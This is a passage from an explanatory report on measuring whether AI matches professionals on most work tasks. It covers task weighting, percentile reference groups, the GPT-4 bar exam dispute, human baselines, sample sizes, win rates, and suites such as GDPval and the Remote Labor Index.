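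These results depend on GPT-5 having matched the tasks correctly, which the researchers checked with human annotators. The paper's main text describes two annotators and 90 sampled tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. Its appendix describes three annotators and 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The two accounts conflict, but errors of about one in ten could not explain a gap as wide as the one between programming and law. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a later suite of computer tasks, deals with this by attaching a confidence label to each match. It gives low confidence to general file management and formatting, which people do in many occupations.

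Newer suites have begun to fill the gaps. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 occupations in 10 major groups, including management and law. It includes work that people would like to hand over to AI. That is useful for developers, but it doesn't produce a representative sample, because people may prefer to keep the tasks that are hardest for AI.

### Four ways to weight a task

Whatever the weights, the calculation has the same form. If w is the weight of a type of task and p is the AI's pass rate on it, then

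weighted share = (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

In an invented economy, 100,000 analysts earn $60 an hour and 400,000 clerks earn $20. Everyone works the same hours. Each occupation has two tasks, and AI can do one of them, which takes up 80% of an analyst's time and 40% of a clerk's.

| Weight | Calculation | Share AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Task count | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| Hours, with both occupations equal | (80% + 40%) ÷ 2 | 60% |
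| Hours and employment | (80,000 + 160,000) ÷ 500,000 | 48% |
| Hours, employment and wages | ($4.8m + $3.2m) ÷ $14m | 57% |

If "most" means more than half, the same AI passes on two of these measures and fails on the other two.

Counting tasks is simple, but the result depends on how O\*NET's editors divided the work. Splitting the tax-return statement into five would give that work five times the weight in a count but would not change the hours spent on it. Weighting by employment stops a small occupation from counting as much as a large one. Weighting by wages reflects how much employers pay for the work, which suits a claim about economic value but makes an hour of a lawyer's time count for several hours of a clerk's. For Suleyman's "most, if not all, professional tasks", combining hours with employment is the most natural choice because it gives the share of professional working time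 that AI could take over.

Official data supply two of the inputs, employment shares and pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* lists office and administrative support at 11.4% of employment, management at 7.2%, and computer and mathematical work at 3.4%. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports average pay of $69,770 a year across all occupations.

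Hours are harder to find, because O\*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated the missing durations for 876 occupations in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. They converted O\*NET's frequency categories into times per day. GPT-5.2 then ranked each occupation's tasks by comparing them in pairs and picking the one that takes longer on a single occasion. An optimisation program searched for durations that fitted the ranking and filled a seven-hour working day. For example, a task that someone does four times a day for 21 minutes each time takes up 84 of the 420 minutes, so its weight is 20%.

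In 64% of occupations, no set of durations fitted the full ranking, so the researchers dropped part of it. They asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, to rank the same tasks. The method's ranking matched the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's did. This supports the order of the durations, but the hours remain estimates because nobody timed the work.

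Weighting tasks by hours instead of counting them can greatly change the results. The researchers applied their weights to earlier ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up considerably. Such tasks made up 37% of an actuary's list but 89% of the working time. For massage therapists, the share fell from 44% of tasks to 16% of working time, because they spend most of the day giving massages.

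O\*NET's own ratings are poor substitutes for hours. Ranking tasks by frequency alone gave an order significantly related to the estimated hours in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and in those the relation was negative on average, probably because the tasks people do most often tend to be quick. GDPval's digital cut-off weights tasks by the average of frequency, importance and relevance, each divided by its maximum. If two tasks are both rated 4 out of 5 for importance and 90 out of 100 for relevance, one that people do once a year gets about three-quarters of the weight of one they do every day. Dominski and colleagues found that simple, importance-weighted and frequency-weighted averages gave nearly identical scores for occupations, but none of those weights measures hours, so their agreement is little evidence that weighting by hours would give similar scores.

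### Correcting a suite's headline score

Suppose that 70% of a suite's tasks are programming, and that an AI succeeds at 80% of these and 30% of the rest. The suite reports

70% × 80% + 30% × 30% = 65%.

If programming makes up only 10% of the work that the prediction covers, the same results give

10% × 80% + 90% × 30% = 35%.

The AI's share of the work falls from more than half to about a third. At these pass rates, it would exceed 50% only if programming made up more than 40% of the work.

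The 10% figure is illustrative but plausible. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US workers, and their share of digital work must be higher because much other work is physical. If about a third of all work were digital, and nearly all computing work were, computing would make up roughly 10% of digital work. Programming alone would make up somewhat less, since people in these occupations also do other work.

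*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) makes this kind of correction to GDPval by weighting occupations by their sector's share of GDP and by employment within the sector. The public version of the suite has five tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so a plain average gives small and large occupations equal weight. However, an occupation that receives 10% of the total weight still has only five tasks, so a different result on one of them moves the overall score by two percentage points. Reweighting also assumes that the tested tasks resemble the untested ones. In the programming example, the 30% might come entirely from spreadsheet work and provide no evidence about law or management, so the verdict needs a separate rule for untested work.

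The tester should fix the weights before the first run and keep them until the prediction is judged. If accountants hand their bookkeeping to AI in 2026, they will spend less time on it in 2027, so updating the weights with new data would give less weight to work that AI had mastered. The three questions about Suleyman's prediction already hold the human standard at its 2025 level, so the employment figures for May 2025 and an O\*NET release from that year fit best.

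## Setting the human level: top 20%, 90th percentile, best in the field

After listing and weighting the tasks, a tester has to decide how good the AI's work must be for a task to count as done. To set this level as a percentile, the tester must first choose a reference group, and that choice can change the verdict.

### One AI, four reference groups

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 can prepare a company's tax return, 100 of those do it for a living, and the profession regards five of the 100 as experts. An AI prepares better returns than the 9,000 adults who lack the skill, 880 of the 900 amateurs who have it, and 60 of the 100 professionals, but worse returns than all five experts.

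| Reference group | Size | People the AI beats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10,000 | 9,940 | 99.4% |
| People who can do the task | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |
| Working professionals | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Recognised experts | 5 | 0 | 0% |

This AI is in the top 20% of adults and of people who can do the task, but not of professionals.

All adults are a sensible reference group for tasks that nearly everyone does, such as filling in a form, but they set too low a standard for specialist work. Amodei's "almost all humans" has this problem. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose an even wider group, the world population. They object that claims of "human level" currently depend on whichever people were easy to recruit, often graduate students or colleagues. Nobody can test a representative sample of humanity, so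 they use a smaller group's results and ask language models to estimate how the world population would do on the same question.

Researchers checked the method on tests whose full results they already knew. On a public reasoning test called ICAR, the models' estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the smaller groups' unadjusted scores. The models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse on that test, so a tester should still recruit real people.

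*A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines the group by schooling, comparing AI with a "well-educated adult". This standard suits tests of general reasoning but has the same weakness for professional tasks.

Working professionals are the natural comparison group for Suleyman's prediction, because employers would otherwise pay them to do the work. Including trainees, or people who qualified long ago and now mostly manage others, lowers the standard, so the group needs a clear boundary. LEAP's definition of AGI also uses professionals, at the 90th percentile.

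A claim that AI will match the best in a field should be tested against recognised experts. A tester can choose them by prizes, rankings or peer nominations, and should publish the list before the test. Anthropic's comparison with Nobel Prize winners gives no percentile, so testing it would mean comparing the AI's work directly with the winners', one discipline at a time.

### The "Levels of AGI" scale

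Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known scale of this kind in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", set five levels of performance above a level for no AI:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
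| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English, a much larger group than professional writers. In the tax return example, the AI would be an "expert" at the 94th percentile, even though 40 of the town's 100 professionals do better work.

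The scale has no level for the top 20%, which falls between "competent" and "expert". Morris and colleagues thought "competent" best matched several earlier definitions of AGI, including one Suleyman published in 2023. This slightly supports reading his "human-level" as the level of a median professional, as the middle version of the question does, though he was describing a different idea then.

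The scale also rates each system as either narrow or general. A general system has to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't provide a list of tasks or a required share. They treat passing a majority of a future benchmark as enough for practical purposes in one passage, but in another they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. An AI at the 90th percentile on 60% of tasks could therefore be an expert AGI under the first passage but not the second. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the narrow-or-general choice and proposed five levels of generality instead. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI.

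*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind team with some of the same members, proposes comparing AI instead with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The team would score an AI separately on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report the share of the sample it beats on each. The "50th percentile" therefore refers to different people in the 2023 scale and the 2026 proposal, and a report that quotes either figure should specify the group.

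### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The choice of reference group caused a public dispute in 2023. On 14 March, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. Half the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays.

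*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) looked for the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. OpenAI's technical report cited no source, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulated exam said in a footnote that they had used a chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts online came from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

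Many people who take the exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
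| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For July, he read the percentile from an Illinois chart. No chart existed for first-time candidates, so he assumed that their scores followed a bell curve. He took its centre from official averages and its width from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those who fail gives

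(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) = 45%.

Martínez's abstract gives about the 48th percentile for this group, which doesn't fit his own table. The exact figure depends on the assumed curve, but removing people with low scores always lowers the percentile of a score above theirs.

The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates in general, but with candidates who passed if the percentile is meant to show how it compares with actual lawyers. OpenAI had written "test takers", and its claim was roughly true of people who took the exam in February, but many readers understood it as a comparison with lawyers, which would make it badly wrong.

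GPT-4's percentile depended even more on its instructions than on the reference group. When Martínez simply told it to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right, which put it at the 48th percentile among candidates who passed. When he added context and worked examples, it got 79.5% right and reached the 82nd percentile. That is a difference of 34 points, compared with 26 points from changing the reference group from February candidates to those who passed. A percentile for an AI therefore needs a description of the test conditions as well as a reference group.

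The essay percentiles are less reliable than the others. The graders were lawyers, but they didn't report being trained to mark bar exams or using an official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good answers" from Maryland, but nobody outside the state's exam board knew what marks those answers had received. Martínez took the graders' score as given when he calculated the percentiles.

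A bar exam is also a poor substitute for legal work. Practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions for clients, and the exam covers general principles instead of the law of a particular state. Candidates take it without books, while GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of legal text. Even the candidates who passed were new lawyers taking an exam, so the 45th percentile doesn't show how GPT-4 would have compared with experienced lawyers doing their jobs.

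### Collecting a human baseline

The bar exam at least had thousands of human results to compare against, but most tests of AI have none. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, found that 146 papers included a human baseline and 305 did not. The baselines that exist are often weak. Romero and colleagues summarise the faults that Wei and others found in a 2025 review: small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

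The best way to recruit people for a human baseline is to draw them at random from a complete list, such as a state's register of licensed accountants. Volunteers from a freelancing site may have more free time than their colleagues, perhaps because they have fewer clients. *TASE* (2025), a test of language models in Chinese, English and Korean, bases its "gold-standard" human level on only three native speakers per language. The researchers checked that the 200 questions they answered were representative of the full 1,000, but didn't check whether the speakers were representative of other native speakers.

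*GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions at work, has a much larger baseline of 8,400 human answers. It recruited online workers aged 23 or older with work experience, left out students and full-time homemakers, and included dummy questions to catch people who weren't reading. Seven people answered each of the 1,200 questions, which is enough for a good overall average, but on a single question each person accounts for 14 percentile points. The participants also weren't recruited from a particular profession, so their results couldn't settle a question about accountants, for example.

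Professionals need something close to their normal fee, or most of those who take part will be people with little other work. An hourly fee with a bonus for quality is closer to the incentives of a job than a flat fee per task, which rewards haste. Participants may also need to be paid to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing AI experiments, paid 24 experienced researchers for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started. That produces a stronger baseline than testing specialists on a topic they haven't thought about for years.

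The time limit can determine whether AI or human experts score higher on a test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites results from RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks. When people and AI had two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now out of date, but testers should still set the time limit to what a client or manager would normally allow for the task.

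People being compared with AI should have the tools and help they use at work. Margondai and colleagues describe a comparison on 304 difficult medical cases, in which an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The AI did far better than these unaided generalists on unusual cases, but the researchers didn't compare it with specialists who could look things up, which would be the more useful comparison for a patient with a rare disease.

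If the claim is that AI equals human ability, the people in the baseline should work without AI. If the claim is that AI can replace professionals, they should have the AI tools that professionals ordinarily use, since the employer's alternative is a professional with those tools. Morris and colleagues similarly say that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace.

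A test can also allow people to use AI for only part of the task. In *TasteVal*, an AI model wrote the code for both the human and the AI participants, but the people had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. The comparison therefore tests judgement separately from programming.

A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce when people work at home. Researchers worry that online workers give their tasks to chatbots, and *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about this. Researchers who had seen a problem were more likely to answer, so the survey can't establish how common the practice is. Supervised sessions are worth the cost when the baseline will decide a disputed prediction.

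**Base year.** The three questions about Suleyman's prediction hold the human standard at its 2025 level, but a tester who starts later can't recruit professionals as they were in 2025. The tester could collect work that professionals finished that year, remove names and dates, and have judges compare it with the AI's work on the same assignments. The tester could also test people today and forbid newer tools, but their unaided skills may have changed. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study is weak evidence of lost skill because it was small and the patients before and after differed, but it is a reason to prefer finished work from 2025 where that exists.

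By late 2025, 21% of US workers said AI did at least some of their work, according to survey figures that Margondai and colleagues cite. The criteria should therefore state whether "2025 level" means professionals with the tools they had that year or professionals without AI.

A report of a human baseline needs enough detail for an outsider to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. The same list works for baselines in accounting or law.

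### How many people a percentile needs

Suppose a tester gives the same assignment to 50 randomly chosen accountants and ranks their scores from lowest to highest. The 40th score is the natural estimate of the 80th percentile. But a different 50 accountants would produce a different 40th score, so the estimate has a margin of error.

In the whole profession, 80% of accountants are below the true 80th percentile. In a random sample of 50, the number below it averages 40, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of

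√(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.8.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, from 34.5 to 45.5. Rounded outwards, this means the true 80th percentile is probably between the 34th and 46th ranked scores. An exact calculation gives a 97% chance that this range contains it, and a 95% chance that the range from the 35th to the 46th does.

In the sample, the 34th and 46th scores are at about the 68th and 92nd percentiles. An AI that beats the 46th accountant has very probably reached the top 20%, and one that scores below the 34th very probably hasn't. If its score is in between, a sample of 50 is too small to tell. With 200 accountants, the range narrows to roughly the 74th to the 86th percentile, and narrowing it to three points on either side of the 80th takes about 700.

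Higher percentiles are harder to measure. In a random sample of 50 people, there is a 60% chance that nobody belongs to the top 1%, so the sample provides almost no information about the "exceptional" level on the Google DeepMind scale. A sample needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from the top 1%.

"Best in the field" is harder still, because the best score in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. On average, the best of *n* people drawn at random from a group ranks *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the way up that group, which is the 67th percentile for two people, the 75th for three and the 98th for 50. *TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and counts the best attempt as the expert level. Two people drawn at random from a profession would both be below its median a quarter of the time. *TasteVal* recruited from leading laboratories, so its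 experts are probably well above the median of all researchers, but the human level on any single task still depends heavily on which experts attempted it.

Burnell and colleagues consider requiring an AI to match the highest score in their human sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also warn that even a 99th-percentile result on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. The comparison is easier in chess, because rankings identify the strongest players and a machine can play them. No such ranking exists for project managers, so testing a sample of them can't confirm that AI beats them all, though one manager who outperforms it would refute the claim.

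### Top 20% on most tasks

The prediction "AI will be in the top 20% on most tasks" may not describe any real professional, though it sounds like it describes a good one. Whether anyone is in the top 20% on most tasks depends on how strongly people's skills are correlated across tasks.

Take ten tasks, and suppose that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each person then has a 20% chance of being in the top 20% on any given task, and reaches that level on two of the ten on average. The chance of reaching it on exactly *k* tasks is

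C(10, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from ten. Adding the results for six, seven, eight, nine and ten gives 0.64%. Only about one person in 157 would be in the top 20% on most of the tasks.

Real skills overlap, so someone who reads carefully and checks her figures will probably be above average at many kinds of desk work. A simple model gives each person one general ability that affects every task, plus a separate talent for each task. The correlation between performance on different tasks is 0 if general ability has no effect and 1 if it alone determines performance.

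| Correlation between tasks | Top 20% on at least six of ten | Top 20% on at least nine of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.0004% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The correlation between people's scores on different tasks is probably high within one occupation and lower across occupations. Testers can estimate it by having each person do several tasks.

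The strict version of Suleyman's prediction requires AI to reach the 80th percentile on at least 90% of tasks in every occupation. If performance on different tasks has a correlation of 0.5, about 2% of professionals would meet a similar requirement on ten tasks within their own occupation, and nobody would meet it in law, accounting and marketing at once. The requirement is still legitimate because a company can hire a different specialist for each task. But an AI that falls short of it may be better than most of the individuals who do the work.

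The proposal by Burnell and colleagues has the same feature. They describe an AI that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. But only about one person in 1,000 would beat the median on all ten if the faculties were unrelated, and one in 11 if each pair had a correlation of 0.5.

If the prediction is that AI will equal a top-20% professional, the tester should average each person's scores across the tasks and then rank people by their averages. The AI has to match the lowest-ranked professional in the top 20%. As with averages across occupations, it is useful to also set a minimum score for each task.

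### What a win rate says about a percentile

Many professional tasks have no numerical score, so judges compare a person's work with an AI's and choose the better one. GDPval reports its results as a win rate, the share of comparisons the AI wins. A win rate isn't a percentile, and confusing the two makes an AI look weaker or stronger than it is.

Suppose that experts' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody works at exactly the same level every time, so the quality of each piece of work also varies by chance, again with a standard deviation of 1, for the AI as well as for the experts. An AI at the 80th percentile of ability is 0.84 above the average expert. When it competes with a randomly chosen expert, three things vary: the expert's ability, the quality of the expert's work that day, and the quality of the AI's. The standard deviation of the difference between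 the two pieces of work is

√(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.73.

The AI's lead of 0.84 is 0.49 of that, which corresponds to a win rate of 69%.

| AI's percentile among experts | Win rate against a random expert |
|---|---|
| 50th | 50% |
| 80th | 69% |
| 90th | 77% |
| 99th | 91% |

A 50% win rate against experts therefore matches the median expert, who would also lose to other experts half the time. Under these assumptions, an 80% win rate corresponds to about the 93rd percentile, not the 80th.

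The conversion between percentile and win rate depends on how much the quality of work varies by chance. An AI at the 80th percentile would win 80% of comparisons if there were no such variation, but only 61% if the variation were twice as large as the spread of ability. Judges' mistakes add further variation and pull every win rate towards 50%. A tester can estimate the variation by having each professional do several tasks and having several judges mark the same work. A 50% win rate matches the median expert however large the variation is, provided that chance is equally likely to help or hurt each side.

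The human work must also come from a typical member of the reference group. A 50% win rate means a higher level than the median professional if the organisers recruited unusually experienced people or had colleagues improve the work first, and a lower level if the people were rushed. The test also needs a rule for ties. If an AI wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40%, its win rate is 40% when ties count as losses, 50% when each counts as half a win and 60% when each counts as a win. Ties should count as half a win when the win rate is converted to a percentile, because two equal competitors then get 50% each.

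Even 200 comparisons leave a wide margin of error. If the AI wins 69% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 63% to 75%, or roughly from the 72nd to the 88th percentile. Under these assumptions, the tester needs more comparisons or a win rate of about 75% to show convincingly that an AI has reached the top 20%.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad each loss is. An AI could write the better contract 69 times in 100 but invent a legal precedent in five of the other 31. Few law firms would rank a lawyer with that record in their top fifth. The criteria for professional work should therefore also limit how often the AI makes serious errors, relative to the professionals in the baseline.

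## Task suites judged by people who know the work

A contract or a set of floor plans has no answer key, so someone who knows the trade has to judge whether it is good enough. Three large studies of AI rely on such judges:

- GDPval, OpenAI's suite of office tasks, in which professionals compare AI's work with a colleague's;
- the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, in which judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work;
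- a study by MIT FutureTech, a research group, in which workers rate AI's written answers on a nine-point scale.

The best results for 2025 AI systems were about 48% on GDPval, 2.5% on the RLI and just over 70% in the MIT study. Taken alone, each would give a very different impression of how close Suleyman's prediction was to coming true.

### GDPval: AI against one professional

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals from 44 mostly digital occupations to write tasks based on their own work. The recruits had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI turned away more than 90% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work the professional produced in response. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison of such suites for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe one of these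 tasks, in which the AI prepares a quote as an account manager at a maker of medical equipment. The AI gets a price list, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and delivers an Excel file.

Another professional from the same occupation then ranks the AI's version against the human's. The files carry no labels, but a judge may still guess which is which from the style, and Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name. For each model, three judges assess each of three attempts at the 220 public tasks. These 1,980 comparisons take more than an hour each, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. Suites that score work automatically, such as Agents' Last Exam (covered in the next section), appeal in large part because they avoid this expense.

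In the first results, from September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work judges rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, compared with 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Counting each tie as half a win gives 67%, or about the 78th percentile under the bell-curve assumptions in the previous section.

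That percentile is a position among the experts OpenAI selected, who are probably better than most people in their occupations. The person who did the human version had also written the assignment, an advantage few employees have. GPT-5.2 Pro might therefore rank higher against ordinary professionals. But each task has only one human deliverable, so nobody can tell whether it was strong or weak by the profession's standards. GDPval can test whether AI matches an experienced professional on self-contained assignments, which is close to the middle version of Suleyman's prediction. Testing the top 20% directly would require several professionals to do each task.

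The researchers also measured how much of AI's speed remains after someone has checked its work. The professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. However, an expert took 109 minutes to review its work, and would have to do the task again whenever the result wasn't good enough. With a win rate of 39%, a professional who tries GPT-5 once and then redoes its failures works

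404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

times as fast as one who never uses it, where 4.5 minutes is the AI's own working time. Even if nothing ever had to be redone, the figure would be only 3.6 as long as the review took 109 minutes. The calculation is somewhat unfair to AI, since managers also check people's work and the researchers left that time out. It still shows why a claim about replacing workers has to count the checker's wages.

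### GDPval scores from automated graders

Many GDPval scores come from an AI grader instead of a professional. OpenAI released its own grader, built on GPT-5. It agreed with human judges 66% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. It agreed with people less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite research in which models favoured their own output, and they still recommend using human experts as graders.

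GDPval-AA, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses the same public tasks with a different scoring method. When Brand and Burnham described it in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged pairs of AI outputs against each other, with no human work in the comparison. The results are Elo scores, like chess ratings, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. On a second version of the test, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1,861 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, more than 100 points ahead of the company's Fable 5. This is evidence that Opus 5 does such tasks better than Fable 5, but it can't show that Opus 5 beats a professional unless professionals' work is scored on the same scale. A "GDPval score" in a press release may be a percentage or an Elo score, so it's important to check which before using it.

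The public tasks are also getting old. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them assume a date that has now passed. One requires an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model working in 2027 could look up what happened. *Joules-to-GDP* describes 83 newer tasks, called GDPWorks, from the company Snorkel AI. They use source material from 2026, cover 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, and typically come with six reference files instead of one. Each task has two human versions, one by an expert alone and one by an expert using AI, so testers get both baselines described in the previous section.

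### Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected projects that people had already completed, mostly through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Freelancers sold the researchers the brief, input files and finished work for each project. One project calls for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features, and another for furniture layouts and bathroom designs for an apartment. The 240 projects in the final set took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

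Three trained judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI passes if its work fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. If the freelancer's version has small flaws, the AI's may have them too. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They call the pass rate the "automation rate", although it measures AI's capability rather than actual automation.

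The best system in October 2025 was an agent called Manus, which completed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Manus's score falls to 1.2% when the projects are weighted by price, because the ones it completed were cheap, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged well, because two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more useful. They reviewed every pass, and they re-examined AI work on 50 randomly chosen projects without finding any that the judges had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, up to 5.8% of rejections could still have been mistakes. The true pass rate could then have been about 8% instead of 2.5%, which is still far below GDPval's 48%.

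By July 2026 the top score had risen to 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that score for Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* report 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. With so few projects, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 21%, much wider than that difference.

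Some of the rise probably comes from better test conditions. Most agents in the first round had about an hour, and an attempt cost $2.34 on average. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for the more expensive Fable 5) and a computer with over 30 professional applications. It also added a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Better software and more time don't explain the whole rise, because Brand and Burnham report that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of such improvements. Someone would have to run a 2025 model under the 2026 conditions to separate the effect of better conditions from that of better models.

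The Center also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human ones. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of about 3%, and then applied it to newer models:

| Model | Pass rate from human judges | Pass rate from AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but gave the new ones two to three times the scores they deserved. The verdict on a dated prediction depends on how well the models perform rather than how they rank, so this kind of error could make a false prediction appear true.

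The RLI compares the AI's work on each project with that of one experienced freelancer. The freelancers who supplied work had completed 89 earlier jobs on average. As with GDPval, nobody ranked them, so a pass shows that the AI did work worth paying for but doesn't show what percentile of freelancers it matches.

The RLI tests Musk's prediction much better than Suleyman's. Musk's "anything digital" includes all of its projects, and in July 2026 the best system still failed on 84% of them. The RLI leaves out most of the work Suleyman named, since it excludes project management, marketing strategy and most legal work, and accounting isn't among its 23 categories.

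### MIT's ratings by workers

The MIT study covers far more kinds of work but uses much smaller assignments. The MIT Sloan article on gradual improvement mentioned in the first section is based on this study. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with the task statements in O\*NET and kept the 62.6% for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words, and five AI models answered each scenario in at most 700 words. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

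The judges were US residents with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for surveys. Each confirmed that a scenario was realistic and then rated the five answers as they imagined a manager would, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 means the answer is usable without edits and just sufficient, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems.

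| Standard | Share of answers, all models | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least sufficient (7 to 9) | 60.0% | 88–97% |
| At least average (8 or 9) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Superior (9) | 27.0% | 78–91% |

The middle column combines 41 models of very different strength, released between June 2023 and August 2025. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models' share of sufficient answers rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study appeared in 2026 but includes no ratings of models from that year.

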